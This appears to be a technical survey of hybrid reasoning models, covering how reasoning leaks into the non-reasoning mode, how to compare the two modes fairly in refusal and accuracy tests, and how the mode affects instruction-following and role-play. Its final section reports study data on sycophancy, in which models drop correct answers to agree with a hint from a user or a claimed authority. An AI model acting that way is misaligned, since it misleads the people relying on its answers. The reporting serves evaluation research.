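Path-Lock Expert tries to reduce leakage by changing the architecture. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks contain most of the weights. Wang and colleagues replaced the single block in each layer with two, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. The system works as follows:

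1. The software looks for the last "/think" or "/no_think" in the prompt.
2. This control token selects the matching feed-forward block in every layer, and the choice stays fixed for the whole response.
3. In training, a reasoning example updates only the reasoning blocks, and a direct example updates only the direct ones. Both kinds of example update the attention parts and the other shared weights.

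Both blocks begin as copies of the original, so the model behaves exactly as before until training makes the blocks differ. It does no more computation per token than an ordinary model, but it has about 1.67 times as many weights. Two separate models would need only a fifth more memory than this, so the design loses most of the memory savings of a hybrid.

The main test compared Path-Lock Expert with an ordinary hybrid trained by the two-phase method. It started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used 27,000 reasoning examples and 27,000 direct answers. A larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reconsideration words. All the results below are with reasoning off.

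| Model | AIME 2024: correct | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: reconsideration words per answer | MATH500: correct | MATH500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 | 94.5% | 1,813 |
| Ordinary hybrid | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 | 83.3% | 1,040 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 | 82.4% | 702 |

On the AIME, Path-Lock Expert's direct answers were less than half as long as the ordinary hybrid's and more accurate. With reasoning on, its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary hybrid's (61.3% against 60.0%). On MATH500, its direct answers were a third shorter and about one percentage point less accurate. This is good evidence that separate feed-forward blocks reduce leakage, and that a model can leak less without losing accuracy. But both hybrids' direct answers were much less accurate than the answers of the model they started from,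 which were far longer.

Training data affected accuracy more than the architecture did. When the researchers trained Path-Lock Expert on an easier set of problems, its direct AIME score was 14.0% instead of 44.7%. Different training data may also explain part of the more dramatic result for Qwen2.5-7B, where Path-Lock Expert scored 26.0% on the AIME and the ordinary hybrid 3.3%. The ordinary hybrid's MATH500 and MMLU results match, to two decimal places, those published for the group's 2025 recipe, which used the easier data. The two models were therefore probably trained on different examples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

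Separate blocks do not eliminate leakage either, and the amount left depended on the starting model. Direct AIME answers averaged 1,329 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5,597 with the original Qwen3-4B hybrid. Wang and colleagues suspect that some reasoning behavior remains in the attention weights, which both modes share.

### New skill or old reasoning?

Leakage can also increase after a model's release, when other people train it further. Many researchers train hybrids only in non-reasoning mode, hoping for better answers without a reasoning trace, and report large gains on maths tests. Two papers from autumn 2026 try to measure how much of such gains comes from leakage by changing the model's internal state and checking the effect on its accuracy.

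As a model reads or writes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. For Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. The average activations differ between the two modes, and this difference gives a direction in which to push the model towards reasoning or away from it. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, calculated it at layer 20:

v = (average activations with reasoning on) − (average activations with reasoning off).

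They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B on 120 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. First they took the original models, left reasoning off, and added a multiple of v to the activations at every token the models generated. This required no training and gave 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain achieved by each model's best further-trained version. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 45.1%, compared with 47.2% for the best further-trained version.

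This shows that a push towards reasoning mode could produce such gains, but not that it did so in the trained models. Liu and Honavar therefore also ran the experiment in reverse. They measured how far training had moved each model along v, subtracted that amount while the model wrote, and calculated what share of the gain disappeared:

leakage ratio = (trained accuracy − accuracy after subtraction) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy).

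For the best version of Qwen3-8B, subtraction lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 34.9%, so the ratio is (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8), or about 42%. Across the nine trained versions with a clear gain, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. It was about 50% after reinforcement learning and about 60% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is unsurprising because the examples were reasoning traces, and training in non-reasoning mode taught the models to write such traces as direct answers.

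Control experiments make it unlikely that subtraction simply broke the models. Subtracting the corresponding amount along a random direction barely changed accuracy. The original subtraction also raised accuracy in two versions of MiniCPM that had become worse in training and had moved away from reasoning mode. Subtraction did do some damage to the version with the highest ratio, 79%, which fell into repetitive loops in 28.2% of its responses afterward, up from 4.8%. That makes the 79% figure less certain than the others, but loops explain little of the overall result, because 91% of the average accuracy loss remained among responses that ended normally.

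*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used a different intervention on Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning with reasoning off had raised the model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems from about 17% to 43%. The average direct answer had grown from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and now contained 13 reconsideration words instead of about one. The researchers found eight directions per layer that best separate the two modes, by having the original model read the same text after a reasoning prompt and after a non-reasoning prompt. They then ran the original and trained models side by side on the same tokens and copied this part of the activations from one to the other:

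h_target ← h_target + QQᵀ(h_source − h_target).

Here h is a model's activations at one layer, and Q contains the eight directions. The operation replaces the target's values along those directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Directions copied | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain passed to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
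| Eight along which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight at random | −3% | 10% |

Each condition had only 180 responses, so the percentages are rough, but the first row still differs greatly from the others. The researchers chose the main comparison before seeing any AIME results.

They also multiplied the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the weights. With the changes tripled, the model scored 72% in non-reasoning mode, just short of the original model's 74% with reasoning on. It also wrote a closing think tag in 51% of its responses, although the template had already closed the block. The original model never did this in 1,260 non-reasoning responses. The extra tag typically came 91% of the way through a response, almost exactly where a reasoning trace normally ends. This is hard to explain as a new way of solving problems, since the reward had nothing to do with the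 tag.

The study also gives a plausible explanation of how this happens. Only a few attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, put much weight on the empty think block. When the researchers kept the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it, the activations of the original Qwen3-8B moved 78% of the way to reasoning mode. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved them 3%. Much of the change from reinforcement learning passes through some of the same heads, so training appears to weaken the signal that keeps reasoning off. The reward depended only on the final answer, but correct attempts at a problem tended to resemble reasoning-mode text slightly more than wrong ones did, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded leakage.

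For reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, Liu and Honavar attribute 42% to 49% of the gain to leakage, while the later study attributes 75%. The two studies trained and tested the models differently, and Liu and Honavar changed one direction in one layer, whereas the later study changed eight directions in almost every layer. When the later study copied only one direction per layer, it removed just 22% of the gain, so the estimate depends on how much of the model's state the researchers change.

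Liu and Honavar point out that a single direction may miss other forms of leakage, so the rest of the gain is not necessarily new skill. The intervention itself may also cause some of the accuracy loss. The evidence is strong that leakage causes a large part of these gains in competition maths, but it does not establish an exact share. Neither study tested other subjects.

### What the off setting should promise

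Users may sometimes welcome leakage. In Liu and Honavar's tests, the original Qwen3-8B solved 17.8% of the problems with 4,268 tokens per answer in non-reasoning mode, and 55.7% with 17,782 tokens in reasoning mode. The best further-trained version solved 47.2% with 9,293 tokens, which is about 85% of reasoning-mode accuracy for roughly half the tokens. But users who had turned reasoning off to get quick replies would have to wait for more than twice as many tokens as before.

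A developer has to decide which of these users the off setting is for. If the developer promises only that there will be no separate trace, the chat template can usually ensure that, and reasoning that leaks into the answer may be acceptable. If the developer promises low cost and quick replies, they should set a target for answer length and treat a large increase as a failure, even when accuracy improves. For labelling or filling in forms, where any written reasoning gets in the way, the developer can also restrict the output to the required format and test whether accuracy drops without the extra text.

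The tests should use the kinds of request the model will receive, because leakage varies greatly between tasks. Wang and colleagues found that, with reasoning off, the original Qwen3-4B hybrid used 2.54 reconsideration words per answer on the 2024 AIME, but only 0.12 on MATH500 and 0.01 on the science and maths subjects of MMLU. A company that uses the model for simple factual questions may hardly notice the leakage. Average length can also vary between test runs. Their paper gives this model's direct AIME answers an average of 4,636 tokens in one table and 12,506 in another, without explaining the difference. A developer who tracks leakage over time should therefore keep the prompts, sampling settings and output limit fixed.

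Before claiming that further training improved the direct mode, a developer should also compare the trained direct mode with the original model's reasoning mode at several thinking budgets. If the original model does as well with the same number of tokens, users could get the same result by turning on its reasoning with a cap. Liu and Honavar recommend this comparison but did not run it, so it is unclear whether their trained models use tokens more efficiently than a capped reasoning mode.

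## Setting up a fair comparison of the two modes

In a fair comparison, only the mode changes. But the sampling settings, the number of tokens left for the answer and the accuracy of the grading often change with it, and their effects can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a hybrid model refuses more of 200 prompts with reasoning off.

### Holding everything else fixed

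The tester can set up the experiment as follows:

1. Choose one exact version of the weights and run both modes on the same hardware and software.
2. Write each prompt once, and use the same system prompt and chat template in both modes.
3. Set the mode explicitly, because defaults differ even within the Qwen3.5 family.
4. Save the exact tokens that the model reads in each mode and compare the two strings. For Qwen3, they should differ only by the empty think block.
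5. Try a few dozen prompts and confirm that the mode took effect. With reasoning on, the output should contain a trace and a closing think tag. With reasoning off, it should contain neither.

With Hermes 4, the tester cannot use the same system prompt in both modes, because a paragraph in it turns reasoning on. The best option is to keep the rest of the prompt the same and publish both versions.

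Direct answers may still contain leaked reasoning. The tester should report the length of the direct answers but keep those with leaked reasoning in the main comparison, since users who turn reasoning off will also receive such answers.

The software that runs a model can affect its results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only this software moved the harmful-answer rate by 8.9 percentage points. It is therefore risky to compare a new run with reasoning on against someone else's published result with reasoning off. Teknium and colleagues sent all their benchmarks to the same running copy of the software for a similar reason.

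### Sampling settings

A model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A higher temperature gives unlikely candidates a better chance, while top-p removes the least likely ones. A presence penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. Evaluators of hybrid models have handled these settings in different ways:

| Evaluator | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
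|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, presence penalty 1.5 |
| Teknium and colleagues | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Same, unless a model's developer recommends otherwise |
| Kojic and colleagues | Always the most likely token | Same |

(The first two rows give the settings for most tests. Creative writing had different ones.)

Testing each mode with its recommended sampling settings shows what users are likely to get, but some of the difference between modes may then come from the sampling. Identical settings better isolate the effect of the mode, although at least one mode may then run with settings its developer advises against. A tester who can run both comparisons should use the recommended settings for the main result and identical settings as a check. If the gap nearly disappears under identical settings, sampling probably caused much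 of it.

Sampling settings can affect safety directly. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two models after safety training and found that higher temperatures generally produced more harmful answers. On one set of difficult prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. This suggests that the step from 0.6 to 0.7 matters little, but it doesn't show how Qwen's presence penalty affects safety. Common refusal tests don't specify sampling settings, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) points out, so two groups can run the same test with different settings.

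In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless zero is the temperature of interest. A model that refuses a prompt in 60% of attempts at a normal temperature might refuse it every time at zero. The result looks more stable, but it no longer shows how close the decision was, and the average can shift.

### Unfinished traces

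If both modes have the same limit on total output, reasoning mode has less room for an answer because the trace uses some of the tokens. Verma gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens per question on a set of school maths problems. With reasoning on, the trace used all 256 tokens, and the model never reached an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the grading program found some correct numbers in the unfinished traces. With reasoning off, the model scored 51.6% under the same limit and 93.2% with 1,024 tokens.

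A generous token limit reduces the number of responses cut off but may not eliminate the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens, yet in its 8-billion-parameter comparison, 9.2% of responses to AIME problems were cut off with reasoning on and 6.8% with it off. On MATH-500, both figures were below 1%. On GPQA, responses were cut off more often with reasoning off (2.3%) than with it on (0.2%). The tester therefore needs to measure the cut-off rate separately for each mode and dataset.

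Raising the limit further may not help. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), doubling the limit from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the share of responses that were cut off. Some models also stop early without closing the trace. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that after one kind of fine-tuning, 78.9% of a model's traces on school maths problems were unfinished, although none had reached the limit. Testers should therefore count both responses that hit the limit and responses with no closing tag.

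Some researchers deal with incomplete answers by turning reasoning off. *Same question, different history* (2026) did this with GLM-5.1, and the share of complete answers rose from about 23% to about 95%. That was reasonable for a study of how models answer questions in different languages, but it wouldn't work for a comparison of the two modes, which needs answers from both.

The tester has to decide in advance how to count unfinished reasoning traces. Suppose a model in reasoning mode receives 200 harmful requests, leaves 20 traces unfinished, and gives a harmful answer to 36 of the other 180.

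| Treatment of the 20 unfinished traces | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Safe responses | 36 / 200 = 18% |
| Missing data | 36 / 180 = 20% |
| Harmful responses (the worst case) | 56 / 200 = 28% |

For a maths test with a fixed token budget, it is fair to count an unfinished reasoning trace as a wrong answer, because the user gets no solution within the budget. But it should not count as a refusal, since the model has not declined anything. In tests of refusals and harmful answers, it is best to treat unfinished traces as missing data in the main analysis, and also to report what the rates would be if all or none of them had shown the behaviour being measured. A paired comparison then has to leave out, in both modes, any prompt with an unfinished trace in either mode. If many prompts drop out, the rest may no longer represent the original set.

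Another option is to close the trace and force an answer, but this tests a thinking budget rather than ordinary reasoning mode. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) forced answers after 2,048 tokens when comparing two training methods. On one test, 41.9% of traces from one method reached the limit, against 35.5% from the other. Because this difference could affect the scores, the paper reported the comparison only descriptively.

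A fair comparison also needs a rule for technical failures. By default, Nous Research's evaluation software stops with an error when a request repeatedly times out, instead of silently marking the answer wrong.

### Grading answers and traces

The main comparison should score only final answers, because they are the only output that both modes produce. The reasoning trace needs a separate score, particularly if users can read it.

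A single score for the trace and answer together reveals little about the trace. Wang and colleagues, who tested models that read both images and text, graded Qwen3.5-4B's final answers and then its complete outputs. Their published rates imply that about 55% of its reasoning-mode answers to the harder prompts were unsafe, and the judge rated 54.6% of the complete outputs unsafe. The figures are nearly the same because an unsafe answer usually makes the whole output unsafe. It is more informative to grade the trace alone and report how often an unsafe trace precedes a safe answer. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and divides each trace into short passages, to distinguish those that recognise a request as harmful from those that explain how to carry it out.

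Teknium and colleagues found that automatic graders disagreed on 7.3% of GPQA answers, which would be about 15 answers in a set of 200. Grading mistakes that are equally common in both modes may largely cancel out when the modes are compared. But the modes can lay out their answers differently, so a program that expects a particular format may fail more often in one mode. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B outputs and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%.

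A language model can judge refusals and harmful answers, but the tester should remove the trace and think tags before it grades the final answer, because seeing the trace or knowing the mode may influence the judge. People should also label a sample from each mode, so the tester can check whether the judge is equally accurate on both. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 89.4% of labels for passages in traces. It agreed with them 98.9% of the time about which of two answers was riskier, but ranking two answers is easier than labelling one. A second judge helps too. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna for their main results and found the same overall pattern with Claude Haiku 5.5.

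### The paired calculation

Because the model receives the same 200 prompts in both modes, the tester can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose they are:

| | Refuses with reasoning on | Answers with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses with reasoning off** | 50 | 30 |
| **Answers with reasoning off** | 12 | 108 |

The refusal rate is 40% with reasoning off and 31% with it on. To calculate the uncertainty, give each prompt a difference dᵢ. It is 1 if the model refuses only with reasoning off, −1 if it refuses only with reasoning on, and 0 if it does the same in both modes. The formula for paired differences in Miller then gives:

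average difference = (30 − 12) / 200 = 0.09

variance of the differences = (30 + 12 − 200 × 0.09²) / 199 ≈ 0.203

standard error = √(0.203 / 200) ≈ 0.032

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error ≈ 0.062

The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 15.2 points. The model probably refuses more with reasoning off, but the difference could be small or quite large.

If the tester treated the two sets of responses as unrelated, the margin would be about 9.3 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing is more precise because the model tends to refuse some prompts in both modes, and the paired calculation removes this shared variation.

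The individual counts are also worth reporting, because the difference alone would hide the prompts for which reasoning made the answer safer. On the 384 harder prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B gave an unsafe answer only with reasoning on for 24.5% of prompts, and only with reasoning off for about 4.7%. The same formula gives a difference of about 20 points, with a margin of about 5.

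### Why repeated runs are not enough

A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Repeated runs average out this randomness, but they use the same prompts, and another 200 prompts might give a different result. If the tester runs each prompt K times in each mode and averages the results, then:

variance of the average difference = (variance between prompts + random variance / K) / number of prompts.

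Increasing K reduces only the random part. Suppose half of the 0.203 in the example comes from differences between prompts and half from randomness. Ten runs per prompt would reduce the margin from 6.2 to 4.6 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 4.4. A single run of 400 similar prompts would also give a margin of about 4.4, and adding more prompts would reduce it further.

Repeated runs can still be worthwhile. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. The study covers tests of ability such as maths and programming, so the result may differ for refusals. A tester who cares only about a fixed list of prompts can ignore the variation between prompts, but then cannot generalise beyond the list.

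The tester should average the runs for each prompt before calculating the margin, because five runs of 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations. Paraphrases of the same request should also be treated as a group. In one case, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped data.

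Comparing a mode with itself also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model as a null test, where any difference must be noise. If 25 of the 200 refusal decisions changed between two runs with reasoning off, many of the 42 changes between modes could be random too. The uneven 30 to 12 split of those changes would still be evidence of a real difference.

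### What to report

A test that uses harmful requests also needs a matching set of harmless ones, because a model can get a low harmful-answer rate by refusing nearly everything. In tests by Kojic and colleagues, the harmful-answer rate of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 20.9% to 6.6% with reasoning on. The share of safe requests it answered rose from 91.2% to 97.6%, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the improvement. Other studies find that reasoning makes answers less safe, so it is more important to report both measures.

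The comparison should also include intermediate thinking budgets, since a small budget can lead to lower accuracy than no reasoning at all. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Gemini solved 67% of AIME problems without reasoning but only 17% when its chain of thought was cut off.

A complete report would include:

- the exact weights, software, hardware, system prompt and chat template, with the tokens that set each mode
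- the share of responses with a trace in each mode, and the length of direct answers
- the sampling settings for each mode, and results with identical settings if available
- the output limit, typical and longest response lengths, and the number of unfinished traces by mode and dataset, with the rule for counting them
- separate scores for final answers and traces
- the grading method and its agreement with human labels in each mode
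- the number of prompts and runs, all four counts from the paired table, and the difference with its 95% margin
- results on harmful prompts beside results on harmless prompts that resemble them
- results with reasoning off, at two or more intermediate budgets, and with no cap beyond the output limit
- the full responses, where it is safe to publish them, so that others can grade them again

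## Instruction-following, style and persona in each mode

Reasoning does not reliably make a hybrid model easier to direct. It slightly lowers some models' scores on instructions that a program can check, but greatly improves Hermes 4's answers to open-ended requests. Its effect on how well a model stays in character is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from selected examples or older models. Developers have to test these abilities separately, because a model that follows a rule such as avoiding commas can still write a dull story.

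### Checkable rules

IFEval contains 541 prompts with rules such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words, and a program checks whether the answer obeys them. Teknium and colleagues tested seven hybrids using lenient scoring, which allows small formatting differences.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.8 | 78.8 |
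| Cogito 405B | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| Cogito 70B | 56.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Hermes 4 scored 3.4 to 4.0 points lower on IFEval with reasoning on at all three sizes, even though its training data included answers that successfully followed the kinds of rules IFEval tests. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the system prompt that turns it on also gives the model an extra instruction to follow. Scores for Qwen3 and the larger Cogito model barely changed.

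Cogito 70B's drop of 36.5 points is probably an artefact. Cogito 405B shows no such gap, and Cogito 70B did better on open-ended requests with reasoning on, which would be odd if it had stopped following instructions. A grader that mistook part of the reasoning for the answer could cause such a drop. Nous Research's published outputs would show whether this happened.

Qwen's own tests show a larger effect on how well a model keeps to a requested length. Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with reasoning off and 73.5 with it on.

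### How reasoning can break a rule

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) compared models' ordinary answers with their answers when prompted to reason step by step. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning, and Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0. But most of these models had no built-in reasoning mode. Turning on built-in reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, had a much smaller effect. Its score fell from 90.6 to 90.2 on IFEval and from 69.8 to 69.0 on ComplexBench, a harder test in which some rules depend on others.

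The researchers also read the answers to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

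Li and colleagues suggest that a model pays less attention to the rules after it has reasoned. Attention weights describe how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the parts of each prompt that state a rule, and then measured the average attention to those tokens while the model wrote its answer:

attention drop = (average attention to rule tokens without reasoning) − (average attention to rule tokens with reasoning).

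With reasoning, attention to the rules fell in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it fell more on average when reasoning had made the answer worse. Some drop is expected, because attention weights add up to one and a reasoning trace adds many tokens to spread them over. The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence that reduced attention causes the failures, but it is still only a correlation. A stronger test would be to raise attention to the rules directly and see whether the failures disappear.

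One attempted remedy was a router, a trained classifier that decided whether each request needed reasoning. It recovered much of the loss on IFEval, but most models still scored slightly lower than they had with no reasoning at all.

### The same weights in both modes

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is a better test for hybrids because only the mode changed. With strict scoring, reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 points (at 14 billion parameters) to 3.52 points (at 1.7 billion). Miller's formula for paired results gives 95% margins of about 2.7 to 3.8 points for these models, so none of the five drops is clear by itself, although all go in the same direction. Three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points, which is also within their margins, and the fourth did not change.

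The average changes are small, but on 10% to 20% of the prompts, Qwen3 obeyed all the rules in one mode and not the other. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule into three groups by how reasoning affected them. The table gives the change in percentage points when reasoning is on.

| Group | Examples | Qwen3, five sizes together | Hunyuan, range of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Keep to a word limit, use a letter a set number of times, include enough placeholders | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
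| Precision | Use no commas, write in lower case, end with an exact phrase, repeat the prompt | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral | Produce valid JSON, write a set number of bullet points, include keywords | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

(The Qwen3 column averages over individual rules, while the Hunyuan column averages over types of rule.)

This split makes sense because a model can use a trace to plan a count or a structure, but one stray comma anywhere in the answer breaks a ban on commas. Since the groups come from the Qwen3 results, the pattern in Qwen3 is partly built in. The stronger evidence is that all four Hunyuan models show it too. The groups do not fully match the earlier study by Li and colleagues, which found that reasoning helped models put their answers in quotation marks. Reasoning made Qwen3 worse at this.

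Answer length explains much of the loss on precision rules. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 20%, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8, while the gain on planning rules was still 3.6 points. This probably overstates the role of length, because the filter kept only 43% of the pairs and dropped the prompts on which reasoning changed the answer most.

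Length may also explain why reasoning tends to help models follow word limits, even though Qwen3-32B did worse on Qwen's length test with reasoning on. An IFEval rule can set only a minimum, such as 400 words. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's median answer was 7 words shorter but its mean answer was 21 words longer, so a few answers must have been much longer. An overlong answer still meets a minimum, but it would count against a model asked for a particular length.

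The failures do not seem to come from overlooking the rule in the trace. Senthil Kumar used a model trained for web search to score how relevant each trace was to the rule. Among planning rules, the average score was highest for the 39 cases in which reasoning turned a success into a failure. This is compatible with attention being the cause, since a trace can cover a rule at length and the model can still attend to it too little when it writes the answer.

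Another experiment in the same study is harder to interpret. For each rule that the model followed in only one mode, Senthil Kumar copied the prompt's activations from that mode into the other, one component and layer at a time, and had the model write its answer again. For 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one copy fixed the problem. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that the information needed for precision rules is more often available before the model starts writing.

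But in Qwen3's standard template, the two prompts are identical up to the empty think block, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Unless the prompts differed in some other way, copying activations across the shared part should change nothing. The fixes might come from tiny numerical differences between runs. Such differences are more likely to alter a long reasoning trace than a short direct answer, and the precision failures were the ones the model repeated with reasoning on.

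### Open-ended requests

Most requests contain no rule that a program can check, so Arena-Hard and similar tests use another language model to judge the answers. The table shows scores from Teknium and colleagues, first with reasoning on and then with it off.

| Model | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | Creative writing | Emotional intelligence (EQBench3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 93.7 / 53.5 | 79.3 / 50.6 | 85.5 / 74.6 |
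| Hermes 4 70B | 90.1 / 56.8 | 77.5 / 49.1 | 84.7 / 73.9 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 83.0 / 50.2 | 61.6 / 35.5 | 77.2 / 58.0 |
| Cogito 405B | 91.0 / 82.8 | 67.4 / 67.9 | 67.2 / 69.5 |
| Cogito 70B | 86.9 / 81.8 | 63.6 / 65.5 | 65.7 / 68.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.9 / 91.7 | 77.5 / 74.1 | 80.0 / 81.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 / 79.6 | 66.6 / 51.6 | 74.8 / 69.7 |

With reasoning off, the largest Hermes 4 model did slightly better on IFEval, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, fell by 40 points. An answer can satisfy every rule in IFEval and still be thin or unhelpful. Teknium and colleagues write that tests judged by a language model have helped them notice degradation that automatic checks miss. By that standard, the Arena-Hard drop shows a serious weakness in Hermes 4's direct mode.

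The judge may exaggerate the gap. Language models often give higher scores to long, developed answers, and a model that has planned its answer is more likely to write one. The scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from length, but the published outputs would allow a comparison of answers of similar length. Even so, this bias cannot be the whole explanation, because direct answers can also do very well on both tests. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.6 on Arena-Hard and 76.7 in creative writing without reasoning.

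The training recipe seems to matter more. Hermes 4 14B and Qwen3-14B began from the same base model, but turning reasoning off lowered Hermes's Arena-Hard score by 32.8 points and Qwen's by only 8.2. The small share of direct answers in Hermes 4's training text may explain the difference, although the recipes differ in many other ways. Qwen's recipe also didn't work equally well for every skill. In creative writing, the gap between modes is 3.4 points for Qwen3-235B but 15 points for Qwen3-14B.

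Without reasoning, both Cogito models wrote slightly better and Qwen3-235B scored a point higher on emotional intelligence. Sam Paech, who developed the writing and emotional intelligence tests, independently verified the results for the largest Hermes 4, so its large gaps between modes are unlikely to come from an error in running the tests.

An example from Teknium and colleagues suggests how a trace might help a model write. When a user asks for a poem about julienne-cut fries in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, Hermes 4 uses its trace to list typical themes, outline the poem and draft seven stanzas. It then gives the user a largely different poem. In direct mode, the model has no trace to draft in. However, the example does not include a poem written in direct mode, so it does not show how much the draft improved the result.

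### Holding a character

Nous Research wants Hermes 4 to take on whatever character its user requests. To test this, Teknium and colleagues wrote a system prompt for an "operator", a harsh realist who mocks weak ideas and refuses to flatter. They gave several models a muddled philosophical argument that reality has no causes. According to the researchers, most models became less polite but reasoned as before, while Hermes 4's reasoning trace also showed an aim to move the conversation away from deference.

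The printed examples only partly support this. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B all attacked the argument in their answers too, so any difference lies mainly in the traces. Hermes 4's trace is informal and assesses the user, while Opus 4.1's lists what the operator has to do. Hermes 4's answer is harsh but also shows poor judgement, because it promises to give the strongest version of the user's position and then argues for the opposite conclusion, that causality is fundamental.

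In a second probe, the researchers edited the chat template to label the model's turn "me" instead of "assistant". With a suitable system prompt, the new label often made Hermes 4 speak as a peer in the first person, with fewer reminders that it was an AI. The researchers describe the effect of the label and prompt together, so the label's own effect is unclear.

These probes are selected examples. Teknium and colleagues do not count how often Hermes 4 kept to a character or compare its two modes, so their claim that it is unusually adaptable is a hypothesis. One could test it by running the operator prompt on a few hundred weak and strong arguments in each mode, then measuring the tone and whether the model still recognises the strong arguments.

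*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, a broader 2025 study, compared 17 models with and without a request for chain of thought. Reasoning was more likely to hurt role-play on four benchmarks and helped on the other two. A closer look at Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggested that the model had to divide its attention between reasoning and acting, and that its language became structured and formal when the character needed to be vivid.

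A hybrid could suffer less from the second problem, because its formal reasoning stays in a separate trace. But the trace may still influence the answer, and some users want to read it. *Thinking in Character* (2025) proposes training the trace to suit the scene. Its method produces both logical and vivid reasoning for scenes of analysis and dramatic interaction, and trains the model to prefer the style that fits.

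Even Hermes 4 does not fully manage this without such training. In another example, a user asks to play supervillains, with the chain of thought in character too. Hermes 4 answers in character, but its trace reads more like an actor's notes. It contains a list of things to establish, such as a code name and a base, and a plan to seem "confident, calculating, and slightly theatrical".

### Agreeing with the user

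One way a model can follow its user too closely is sycophancy, the tendency to give up an accurate or independent answer to please someone. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six models questions with no hint, then repeated them with a wrong answer suggested by either the user or "a Stanford professor". They ran every version once with a request for an immediate answer and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one.

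| Model | User's hint: direct | User's hint: reasoning | Professor's hint: direct | Professor's hint: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

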